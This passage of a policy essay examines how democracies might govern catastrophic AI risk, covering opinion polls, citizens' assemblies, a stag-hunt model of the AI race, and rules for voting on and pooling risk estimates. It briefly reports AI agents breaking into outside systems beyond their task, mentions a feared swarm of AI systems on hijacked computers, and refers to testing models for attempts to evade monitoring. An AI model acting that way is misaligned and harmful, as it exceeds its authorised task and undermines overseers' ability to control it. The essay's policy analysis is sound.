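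A finance minister can't work out from any of these polls how much to spend. A respondent who has never heard of alignment counts as much as one who works on it, and both may be reacting to a film. One person the Associated Press interviewed mentioned *Terminator*. It is also hard to tell from the polls how strongly people feel, because someone who mildly prefers a slowdown gives the same answer as someone who would change their vote over it. Respondents can also support a policy without giving anything up for it. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, but nobody had to choose between the two.

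A more useful poll question would include the price. Shulman and Thornley's package costs each American about $120 a year for ten years and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over that decade from about 1.85% to 1.75%. Pollsters could ask one group whether they would pay that, and another whether they would pay the same for a tenth of that reduction in risk. If both groups were equally willing, their answers would reflect concern about catastrophe but would not help set a budget.

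### Ranking risks together

Another approach is to have people rank the risks. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran a ranking exercise with about 1,000 Americans in partnership with OpenAI. Participants saw two statements about AI at a time and chose the one that mattered more to them, and the organisers built a ranking from the choices. Comparing pairs is easier than putting a long list in order, and it prevents people from calling everything important, as they can in a poll. The ranking was an input in Lazar and Pascal's sense, since OpenAI remained free to ignore it.

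Even experts find ranking risks hard. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy in mid-2024, using a Policy Delphi, a method that aims to bring out disagreements more than to settle them. They dropped ranking questions from the second round after some participants complained that many of the options deserved the same rank. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of the panel chose concentration of power and 46% chose disinformation. Several said they worried more about the near and medium term than about extinction. The panel was small, only three responses came from industry, and all predate the July attack by two years, so the results show what one policy community thought at the time.

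The specialists also considered greater citizen participation very desirable but unlikely. When they had to rank priorities for governing AI, they put it last, behind measures such as safety evaluations and limits on computing power. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that doubts about feasibility explain the low ranking. If everyone who advises governments reasons that way, nobody will fund participation and it will remain infeasible.

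A ranking of risks is also a poor guide to spending, whoever makes it. Suppose citizens rank extinction first and AI-assisted fraud fifth. If another billion dollars would barely change the risk of extinction, because the few people able to do the research already have all the money they can use, it would do more good spent on preventing fraud. Citizens can say how much each harm matters to them, but specialists have to estimate how much of it a given sum would prevent. A budget needs both judgments, and the public should be able to see which came from citizens and which from specialists.

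### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think extinction should not compete with present harms for attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp speak for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates harm from automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying a small, speculative probability by a virtually infinite number of future people. Any other number looks small beside the result, they argue, so discrimination or the working conditions of the people who train AI systems can never come first. They add that companies benefit from the focus on extinction, because work on a distant catastrophe makes them look responsible without threatening their current profits.

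Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) support part of the charge. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little evidence, and little discussion of who owns the infrastructure or holds the power. They conclude that such speculation hinders regulation of present harms. But they collected the papers in September 2024, before AI agents had attacked anyone unprompted. Even if a literature review shows that scholars' arguments are weak, it can't show that those arguments led a regulator to neglect a victim of discrimination.

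*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI, some of which warned of catastrophe. The warnings made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply displace another in individual readers. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and newsrooms, where time is limited and attention to superintelligence can leave less for people whom an algorithm has denied benefits.

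Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only living Americans, so the objection about infinite future generations doesn't apply to it. Spending on preventing extinction hasn't taken much from other budgets either, since they estimated that the world was spending under $100 million a year on catastrophic risk from AI when they wrote. Two of Müller and Spielkamp's other objections still apply: the probabilities are matters of judgement, and a price per life doesn't account for rights. A benefits agency that wrongly accuses a thousand people of fraud violates their rights, even if each of them would have paid only $50 to avoid it.

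One institution could serve both concerns, because much of the work overlaps. Inspectors who can examine a model before its release can test both whether it discriminates against applicants and whether it tries to evade monitoring. A duty to report incidents and the power to take a system off the market are useful whether a medical file has leaked or an AI agent has escaped. Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but fear that people who treat extinction as categorically more important will always override the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see their survey results as a reason to spread effort across all classes of risk.

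The fear that catastrophic risks will override present harms is reasonable, and a legislature can address it in the budget. It could give the agency separate funds for each and require a public vote before anyone moved money between them. It could also set a deadline for answering complaints from people whom AI systems have already harmed. If the backlog of complaints grew every year while the catastrophe team hired more staff, that would support Müller and Spielkamp's concern. The agency could also make the opposite mistake and spend everything on complaints, because angry people press it to resolve them and nobody presses it to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 points.

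## Convening citizens to deliberate

Polls record what people think about AI before anyone has asked them to weigh caution against speed. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A citizens' assembly involves far fewer people, but they spend weeks hearing evidence and arguments before giving their views.

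Long before frontier AI, in the summer of 1976, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for splicing the genes of one species into another. The mayor feared it could cause a plague. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how the city gave the question to a board of residents that included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. They heard evidence for months, then let the research go ahead under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended.

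Observer credits these clear rules with turning Cambridge into a centre of biotechnology. That gives the rules too much credit, since Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway. The case is better evidence that lay people can listen to scientists who contradict each other and still write a workable rule. The city manager picked the members, unlike in a modern citizens' assembly.

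### Which questions suit an assembly

After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, someone had to find out why the agents had gone beyond their task and decide what to do about it that day. A citizens' assembly would have done both jobs badly. Diagnosing a technical failure takes specialist knowledge and has to happen fast, while an assembly usually meets on weekends over several months. The evidence may also include details that would help someone repeat the attack, which is a reason not to share it with a hundred assembly members.

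Assemblies are much better at judging how much risk a society should bear, and for what benefit. Members can answer that without tracing a fault, and a slow process helps because they can reconsider between meetings. Assemblies can also review afterwards whether officials acted properly.

Officials have to use emergency powers within hours, but citizens can set the limits in advance. An assembly might let the head of an AI agency order a company to disconnect a system for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, require a judge's approval for anything longer, and forbid the agency from searching private messages. After an emergency, the same assembly or a new one would check whether the agency kept to these limits. This would partly answer Cremer and Kemp's worry about governments that seize exceptional powers in a crisis.

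People write such limits with a particular emergency in mind, but a rule about disconnecting one company's system is little use against a swarm of AI systems running on hijacked computers in forty countries. The assembly should also say what officials may do when no rule fits, and how soon they must explain what they did.

The question in the mandate should leave room for refusal. "How can companies develop frontier AI responsibly?" assumes that they will develop it. For the training permit, a better question is "What chance of a catastrophe, if any, would justify training this system, and on what conditions?" A narrow question produces an answer that officials can use, but it gives a lot of power to whoever wrote it. Letting the members amend the question reduces that power, but they may then answer a question outside the commissioning body's authority.

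A company, a legislature or an independent organisation can commission a citizens' assembly. A company can change its product the day after it receives the assembly's advice, but it can also ignore that advice. Democracy Without Borders has published a proposal from the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas for a worldwide citizens' assembly to join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. That would give citizens real power, though over only one company. A legislature has authority over all the companies in its country, but its leaders may commission an assembly mainly to postpone a decision.

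Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists a cheaper option, an expert body with money to commission deliberation from existing assemblies. For example, a standing assembly on climate change could consider AI's effect on the environment. This saves the cost of recruiting, but few of these assemblies have a subject that would lead them to discuss human extinction.

### Drawing the members

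Organisers usually draw lots twice. They invite thousands of people at random, then select members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The second draw corrects for groups that rarely accept, but only on characteristics that the organisers measure. Suppose a third of the population is worried about AI, and worried people accept twice as often as others. Half of the volunteers will be worried, so an assembly that matches the census can still have too many worried members. Organisers can correct for this by also selecting on attitudes, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 with concern about climate change. Pay and childcare help to bring in people who would otherwise refuse, but make the assembly more expensive.

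The size of the assembly also matters. Suppose 55% of the population would support a pause in frontier training after hearing the evidence. A random group of 40 people would fail to produce a majority for the pause about 32% of the time, a group of 100 about 18% of the time, and a group of 447 only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that members decide independently, but people who spend several weekends together influence one another. A legislature should therefore treat a 52 to 48 vote in an assembly of 100 as roughly a tie.

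Recruiters can also take shortcuts. In 2018, the organisers of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through friends and relatives. The assembly had finished its work on abortion by then, but opponents of a decision on AI would use a similar mistake to attack it. Drawing the names in public and having an outsider check the list takes little effort by comparison.

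### Choosing the witnesses

Most members will know little about frontier AI beyond what the witnesses tell them, so whoever chooses the witnesses can steer the result without tampering with the vote. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years and select three "constitutions" for AI from a pool of candidates. They would first spend three months learning about AI from material compiled by experts in government and industry. Three months is generous, but the material would come from the industry whose products the members would judge and from a government that may want to promote that industry.

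The opposing teams of experts from the hearing on risk estimates could testify here as well, with equal time and money. Equal time can make a fringe opinion look like half of the field. Dividing the time according to how many experts hold each view can give minority views too little, and would have silenced many early warnings in the history of science. A reasonable compromise is for the teams to write one briefing together, marking every point on which they disagree, and for the members to call their own witnesses once they know enough to see what is missing.

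To check whether the witnesses were too one-sided, organisers can ask each member, before the vote, to write down the best argument against the recommendation they favour. If most members can't think of one, they have probably heard only one side.

### Discussion and voting

A hundred people can't hold a conversation, so assemblies break into small tables with a facilitator. The rules at the tables affect which ideas advance. In 2024, Taiwan held an assembly on online scams that used AI-generated fakes of real people. According to Tang, the digital minister at the time, its 447 members sat at tables of ten, and anyone with an idea had to convince the other nine before it could advance.

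This rule favours proposals that nobody strongly dislikes. Suppose one person in ten would never accept a pause in AI development. If the organisers seat people at random, someone who proposes a pause has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of sitting with nine people who might agree. The rule may be acceptable for deliberations about scam adverts, which have few defenders. On existential risk, it would probably favour weak compromises, so facilitators should also forward ideas that a large minority supports.

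Members should then vote in secret on each recommendation separately, and the assembly should publish the counts with the minority's reasons. This matters more if organisers use AI tools to draft the group's statements, because polished wording can hide disagreement.

Organisers can find out whether deliberation changed participants' minds by asking them the same questions before and after. Deliberative polls, which put a random sample through a weekend or so of briefing and discussion, use this method. A comparison group that doesn't deliberate makes the result more reliable. Suppose an accident in the news raises support for a pause from 50% to 57% in the comparison group, while support among participants rises from 50% to 62%. Deliberation then explains about five points of the participants' twelve-point rise.

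### What deliberations on AI have produced

Taiwan's assembly has the most impressive claimed results. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what should be done, and the assembly's 447 members then worked on the answers. Tang says 85% of them agreed to the final package and the other 15% could live with it. Legislators from several parties supported it, and in July 2024 Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify who is advertising. Tang also says adverts impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

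These claims come from a minister who helped convene the assembly, and deliberation alone can't explain the 94%, because the law and its enforcement account for much of it. Still, few consultations on technology have led to any law.

The AI centre at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, Switzerland, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens produced 20 proposals. It also covers a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland.

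Meta has run the largest deliberations. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups in 2022 to discuss harassment in the company's virtual reality. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the discussions. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025), the lab's associate director complains that a small group behind closed doors usually decides how AI systems should behave. She is right, although her lab has an interest in companies commissioning more forums.

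| Deliberation | Participants | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 | Scams and fake adverts | Support from several parties; anti-fraud law |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | AI in general | 20 proposals |
| Meta, 2022 | nearly 6,500 | Harassment in virtual reality | Advice to the company |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | over 1,000 each time | Generative AI, including chatbots | Advice to the company |

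The figures in the table don't measure whether people changed their minds. Tang's 85% is the share of people who agreed at the end, and many of them may have agreed at the start, since scammers are widely disliked. The forecasters in the earlier study barely changed their views after debating existential risk for weeks. One guess is that ordinary citizens might change theirs more, because they have no published predictions to defend.

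The subjects were also easier than existential risk. The members in Taiwan and Meta's participants considered how to control an existing product, and nobody asked them whether a company should build a more dangerous one.

Other exercises that people call democratic involved little deliberation. In 2023, roughly 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for Anthropic's model, and Landemore notes that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But a small internal team, advised by the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to try out ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach would have allowed.

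### A duty on officials to answer

Ireland's assembly on abortion shows how citizens' recommendations can become law. Since 1983, the Irish constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and politicians were afraid to change it. From November 2016 to April 2017, 99 citizens chosen at random met for five weekends, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. 87% voted against keeping the clause as it stood, and 64% wanted abortion to be legal for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Many politicians thought the public would never go that far. A parliamentary committee then studied the report and, in May 2018, 66% of voters voted to remove the ban. By the end of the year, a new law allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

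The members had no power to change anything themselves, but when parliament set up the assembly, it also decided what would happen to the report. A committee of both houses had to consider the recommendations on abortion. The government had to respond to each one and give a timetable for any referendum it accepted, so it could not have ignored the assembly without the public knowing.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate went worse. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", and its 150 members had made 149 by June 2020. He immediately rejected three, and his government weakened many others. The members gave the government's response an average mark of about 3 out of 10. Macron's promise was stronger than anything the Irish government had offered, but it depended on him alone.

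The same Irish assembly also considered fixed-term parliaments, but no reform followed, so good procedure is not enough to produce reform. Abortion had campaigners on both sides who kept pressing the issue. A decision on AI would also have to bind companies that can move abroad, a problem Irish referendums have not faced.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, identifies the usual failure, in which citizens deliberate and issue recommendations but can't trace any effect. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* similarly warns that online participation platforms in the United States and Singapore can attract plenty of engagement but give people little influence without institutional commitment.

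For the training permit, the legislature could promise to answer each recommendation within, say, 60 days and to hold a recorded vote on any it rejects. It would still make the final decision but would have to give reasons. An assembly with binding power would be harder to ignore, but its unelected members could overrule representatives who answer to voters. The duty to answer has become a formality if officials accept every proposal for more education and reject every one that would delay a product.

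### The race as a stag hunt

Even if a perfect national assembly recommended a slowdown, its government might refuse because a rival country would race ahead. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose an assembly to deal with this problem. They see two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and American companies' best excuse for racing each other is the race with China.

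Landemore and Tang think such races look more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after a hare. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country can win by racing.

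Some invented payoffs show how much trust is needed. Each side chooses between pacing, which means slowing down, and racing.

| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival paces | Your payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is always worth 3. Pacing is better only if 4*p* > 3, or *p* > 75%. A government that puts *p* at 70% will race, even though both governments would be better off if both paced. Pacing is harder to justify with several rivals. If three other companies are each 90% likely to pace, independently, the chance that all three do is only 73%.

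On this account, the players need assurance more than coercion. Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Suppose a government starts out 60% confident. An inspector would clear an honest rival 95% of the time and a cheating one 20% of the time. If the inspector clears the rival, the government's confidence should rise to

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88%

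That is enough for the government to pace. If the inspector missed half of the cheats, the government's confidence would rise only to 74%, and it should still race. If it believed the inspector would clear anyone, it would learn nothing from the report and stay at 60%. This is why Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could reassure a rival government. The companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply.

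Their alternative is a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both frontier companies and national governments. This is a clever way to create a body everyone could trust, because a random group of people has no common employer or nationality. But an assembly can't inspect a data centre, and deciding whether a rival is secretly training a model is close to the technical diagnosis that assemblies do badly. An assembly would be more useful for setting the limits that inspectors enforce and for choosing inspectors whom no company pays.

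The argument also depends on the payoffs. Let *r* be the payoff from racing while the rival paces, which was 3 in the table. Pacing is then better when

4*p* > *rp* + 3(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 3/(7 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 7

If *r* is 3.5, the government must be 86% confident that its rival will pace. If *r* is 4, even certainty only makes pacing as good as racing. Above 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the government will race however confident it is. With *r* = 5, for example, a government that knows its rival will pace gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing.

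Donald Trump apparently sees it that way. Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead is worth less than it looks if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Both positions depend on the disputed risk estimates. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, and the other payoffs stay the same. Racing against a pacer is then worth less than 4 only if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. A leader who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of 10% would still want to race.

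Such a leader would need a penalty as well as assurance. If *r* is 5 and other countries reliably impose a penalty of 2 on anyone who races against a pacing rival, the payoff from racing falls to 3 and the game is a stag hunt again. If they catch only half of the cheats, the average penalty is 1, so the average payoff is 4 and racing is still at least as good as pacing. Governments would have to impose these penalties, because assemblies can't.

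### A global assembly

Landemore and Tang have worked on such ideas since at least 2023, when they and a co-author published *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* in Fortune. In August 2026, Landemore proposed a global process with three tiers that would run at different speeds.

She would begin with a consultation through the AI platforms themselves, because ChatGPT alone has over a billion monthly users. Within months, this consultation could produce a draft statement of what people want AI to do and never do, broken down by region so that a global average didn't hide disagreements. Next, people would deliberate with each other online and correct the draft. Finally, national and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the earlier texts. The United Nations (UN) would be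 the natural convener of the global assembly.

If time ran out, there would at least be a draft. But the fastest tier depends on the companies whose conduct is in question, and it would include only people who use their products. Landemore concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy, but replies that the early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. With existential risk, there may not be time for such a correction.

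In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025), Reema Patel and Rich Wilson describe a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. Both work on the project, and under their plan it would begin with climate change and turn to AI in early 2026.

A related campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. It published a white paper in July 2026 and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The Social Science Research Council also sees opportunities for such deliberation in the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the AI summit due in Geneva in 2027. These efforts could be valuable in a few years, but they are moving much more slowly than the AI companies.

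A global text would also lack the force of law. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She hopes countries that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research or to agreements on chip supply. That would be a real penalty only if the countries that make the chips agreed to it.

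### Too slow for AI?

Ireland took 18 months to go from the assembly's first weekend on abortion to the referendum, and another seven to pass the law. Amodei fears a far more dangerous swarm within six to twelve months of his September essay. An assembly that began after an attack by such a swarm could only review what had happened.

Setting limits before an emergency is one way around this. Another is a standing assembly, whose members already know the subject and can meet at a week's notice. Members would also get to know the lobbyists, so a third of them might be replaced each year. The most direct solution is to pause the work during deliberation, as Cambridge did when it suspended the riskier DNA experiments while its board met. A government could suspend the largest training runs, but a pause has drawbacks, and companies would push for a short assembly. The delay that Anthropic announced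 in November, until at least January, would hardly be long enough to invite the members.

### Everyone who wasn't invited

An assembly of 100 people leaves out nearly everyone. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight Institute, makes the broader criticism that enthusiasts for assemblies imagine democracy without politics. It argues that people form their political views as members of lasting groups, such as parties, churches and social movements, and that democracy survives because the losers expect another chance to win. A group that meets for a few weekends and goes home can't make a bargain and keep it.

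Their example is the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate until patients and donors' families demanded a place in it. The groups had different interests and dealt with each other repeatedly over ten years. They reached a compromise that most could accept, though not everyone was entirely happy with it. The authors conclude that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition but not replace it.

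The critics are right to oppose replacing elected legislatures with citizens' assemblies. Landemore's recent book, *Politics Without Politicians*, proposes doing so, and in *Can We Save Democracy?*, a reviewer for The Nation objects that she would rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". People who dislike an assembly's decision can't vote its members out. The objection has much less force against an assembly that advises an elected legislature. The Irish case supports both sides, since campaigners and voters completed the work the assembly had started.

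The kidney example is less helpful for existential risk. Ten years is too long, and the losers of a bad decision about AI may not get another chance. There is also no established group for people who might die in an AI catastrophe, because everyone might. An assembly could help such a public form by giving parties and movements a concrete proposal to fight over.

Tang accepts part of the criticism. Tang thinks a random sample saves time, because 1,000 people tend to agree on the same things as 10,000 would, but that most of the world still hasn't been invited. Tang would therefore add more direct democracy and local venues where anyone can contribute. The claim about samples is plausible when everyone hears the same evidence. But such agreement doesn't make people outside the sample feel bound by the result, so broadcasting the hearings and letting the public submit questions would be worth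 the small extra cost.

### States that stay away

At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the United States opposed a global regulatory body for AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios wanted countries to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders, though opening data centres to inspectors would be harder than calling for cooperation.

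A global assembly chosen in proportion to population would appeal even less to the US government. Out of 1,000 members, about 40 would be American and about 170 Chinese. Organisers would need the Chinese government's permission to recruit in China, and Americans could reasonably ask whether those 170 people were free to say what they thought. Giving each region equal weight would ease some of these fears, but organisers could no longer claim that the assembly mirrored the world's population.

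The organisers could start without the United States and China and hope that the result shamed them into joining. That is sensible for advice on values, since a recommendation from 190 countries is worth having. It doesn't work for assurance, which is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation fails if even one player stays out. American and Chinese officials would have to accept the same inspectors before any assembly could vouch for the pace of AI development. Until they do, American citizens can deliberate about American companies, because their own legislature has the power to act on their conclusions.

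## Choosing a decision rule when disagreement remains

Suppose an assembly of 100 members has heard all the evidence on the training permit and still disagrees about the risk. Forty members put the chance that the system causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 35 put it at 5% and 25 put it at 30%. More discussion might bring them slightly closer, but the company is waiting for an answer. The assembly needs a rule for turning these opinions into a yes or no, and different rules can give different answers.

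### Voting rules

The assembly can approve a system that turns out to be catastrophic, or refuse one that would have been safe and useful. Unless the members learn something new, changing the voting rule can make one of these mistakes less likely only by making the other more likely.

| Rule | Mistake it guards against | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Neither in particular | Members in the middle |
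| Supermajority to proceed | Approving a dangerous system | People who worry about the risk |
| Supermajority to stop | Refusing a safe system | The company and people who expect large benefits |
| Minority veto | Approving a system that one group finds intolerable | Whichever group holds the veto |
| Humanity-wide consent | Imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it | Anyone who wants to keep things as they are |

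Requiring a supermajority to proceed already gives a large enough minority a veto. If approval takes 67 votes out of 100, any 34 members can block it. A separate minority veto differs from this only when it belongs to a particular group, such as the members from one region. Such a veto can protect people whom majorities tend to overlook, but someone has to choose the group, and its members can trade their veto for an unrelated favour.

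A hypothetical example illustrates how large the drawback of a supermajority rule can be. Suppose each member independently has a 55% chance of judging correctly whether the system is dangerous.

| Rule | A dangerous system goes ahead | The assembly refuses a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 51 votes to proceed | about 13% | about 18% |
| 67 votes to proceed | under 0.01% | about 99% |
| 67 votes to stop | about 99% | under 0.01% |

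With members this unreliable, requiring 67 votes to proceed is almost the same as a ban. If each member were right 80% of the time, the same rule would block a safe system less than 0.1% of the time. A cautious rule therefore blocks far fewer safe systems when good hearings have made members more reliable. Real members make many of the same mistakes as one another, so the actual figures would be less extreme.

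The required majority can also vary with the proposal. An assembly might require 51 votes to allow another month of testing, but 67 for a training run ten times larger. The economist Hans Gersbach illustrates the gains from flexible majority rules, but he also shows that no constitution can guarantee the best outcome when the size of the losses and benefits is uncertain, as it is with frontier AI. A flexible rule may therefore be an improvement, but it won't remove the need to choose between the two mistakes.

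### Pooling the estimates

The assembly could instead combine its members' estimates into a single probability and compare that with a risk threshold. The simplest way is to take the median, which is 5%. The mean is higher:

0.40 × 0.1% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% ≈ 9.3%

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the 100 odds together and takes the hundredth root. For the three groups, this gives

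0.001001⁰·⁴⁰ × 0.0526⁰·³⁵ × 0.4286⁰·²⁵ ≈ 0.0182

Odds of 0.0182 correspond to a probability of about 1.8%.

Suppose every member accepts the same threshold and votes to proceed if their own estimate is below it. If the threshold is 6%, 75 members would vote to proceed, but only 40 would if it is 2%.

| How the assembly decides | Threshold of 6% | Threshold of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Proceed | Stop |
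| 67 votes to proceed | Proceed | Stop |
| 67 votes to stop | Proceed | Proceed |
| Veto for any 20 members | Stop | Stop |
| Median (5%) | Proceed | Stop |
| Mean (9.3%) | Stop | Stop |
| Geometric mean of odds (1.8%) | Proceed | Proceed |

If the threshold is 6%, three quarters of the members want to proceed, but an assembly that relies on the mean has to stop. If the threshold is 2%, 60 members want to stop, but an assembly that relies on the geometric mean of odds has to proceed. The members hold the same opinions in every row, so whoever chooses the method may be choosing the outcome, which makes this seemingly statistical choice a political one.

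There are still reasons to prefer one method to another. The mean is correct if one of the three groups has the right figure and each member is equally likely to belong to it. The geometric mean of odds is more consistent when new evidence arrives. Suppose everyone learns of evidence that is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The geometric mean then rises from 1.8% to 6.8%, whether members revise their estimates before or after pooling. The mean rises to 22% if they revise first and to 29% if they pool first, which is awkward for a public body that has to explain its figure.

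But the geometric mean of odds gives a lot of influence to confident optimists. If the 40 optimists said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the pooled estimate would fall to 0.7%, while the mean would hardly change. A single member who said zero would bring the pooled estimate down to zero. The mean has the opposite weakness, since it would rise to nearly 17% if the 25 most worried members said 60%. The median would stay at 5% despite such exaggeration, but it would also stay there if those 25 members had good reason to think that catastrophe was nearly certain. Grossi's doubts about putting a probability on AI's future apply to all three figures.

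Members may also have different thresholds for acceptable risk. Suppose one member of a panel of three estimates the risk at 1% and would accept 0.5%, another estimates it at 5% and would accept 6%, and the third estimates it at 10% and would accept 7%. Two of them would refuse the permit. But the median estimate is 5% and the median threshold is 6%, so if the panel used the two medians, it would approve a permit that most of its members oppose. A direct vote on the permit avoids this but can hide the members' reasons, so the panel should also publish their estimates and thresholds. It should choose its rule before anyone knows the estimates, so that members can't easily pick a rule for the result it gives.

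### When the losers can't reverse the decision

*The Conditions for Majoritarian Obligation* (2015) discusses the sociologist Georg Simmel's question of why an outvoted minority should submit if nobody forces it to. Vobruba (2006) argues in *The Limits of Legitimation* that majority rule depends on outvoted minorities accepting the result rather than leaving the group. Voters who lose a dispute over income tax can accept the defeat because they may win next time and will have lost only some money in the meantime.

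The 25 members who expect a 30% chance of catastrophe have no such comfort, since extinction would leave no next vote and nobody can leave the group that bears the risk. Bangert's *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* describes a similar problem in conflicts over sustainability, where the legitimacy of deciding by markets and majorities looks increasingly doubtful. Democracies already put some decisions beyond an ordinary majority. Pasquino's *The Nature and Limits of the Majority Principle* (2011) gives the example of the constitutional courts in most European countries, whose judges have authority without being elected legislators. Requiring a supermajority for irreversible risks would therefore depart less from democracy than it might seem.

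A ban can also do lasting harm. Repealing it would not bring back people who died because it delayed a cure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a ban that might last for decades, acknowledges that the ban would mean giving up beneficial AI and would open some paths to authoritarian power, though it expects the risk of authoritarian power to be lower than on the current course. A government that gained broad powers to inspect computers might keep them after the ban was no longer needed.

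A mistaken ban is still easier to correct than a mistaken decision to proceed, because most people are alive afterward and can change the law. That is a good reason to require more votes for proceeding than for stopping, but a weaker one if the rule makes the ban permanent in practice. If lifting the ban takes 67 votes out of 100, 34 members can keep it in place indefinitely, whatever the evidence. An expiry date would at least require the ban's supporters to win another vote.

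Approving a system can also be hard to reverse even if no catastrophe follows. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI becomes harder to remove as its use spreads through the economy. A legislature that approved a system as an experiment might find five years later that hospitals couldn't work without it.

### Consent to an imposed risk

Some critics think even a large majority is not enough. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* reports that prominent researchers consider developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent an impermissible imposition. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants people to build neither AGI nor superintelligence, and to build something else instead. These views are appealing because most of the people who would bear the risk cannot vote in the countries that build AI.

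If humanity-wide consent means that everyone must agree, it amounts to a permanent ban. Even if each of 8 billion people independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that they would all agree would be about 0.03%. Infants can't consent at all. The same requirement would also rule out driving, since drivers impose a small risk on every pedestrian they pass, yet hardly anyone thinks drivers need each pedestrian's permission.

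A more practical version would require consent only for risks above some level, and would accept a majority in every region of the world instead of unanimity. This would protect people outside the countries that build AI, but also let the government of a large region delay the decision until it got trade concessions.

Supporters of the technology can object that patients waiting for a cure never consented to a ban. But a ban leaves those patients with a disease they already have, whereas a training run exposes everyone to a new danger that someone else created. Many people think this difference matters morally, though it is less persuasive to someone who is dying, and it doesn't determine how many deaths from delay are worth accepting.

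### Who sets risk thresholds now

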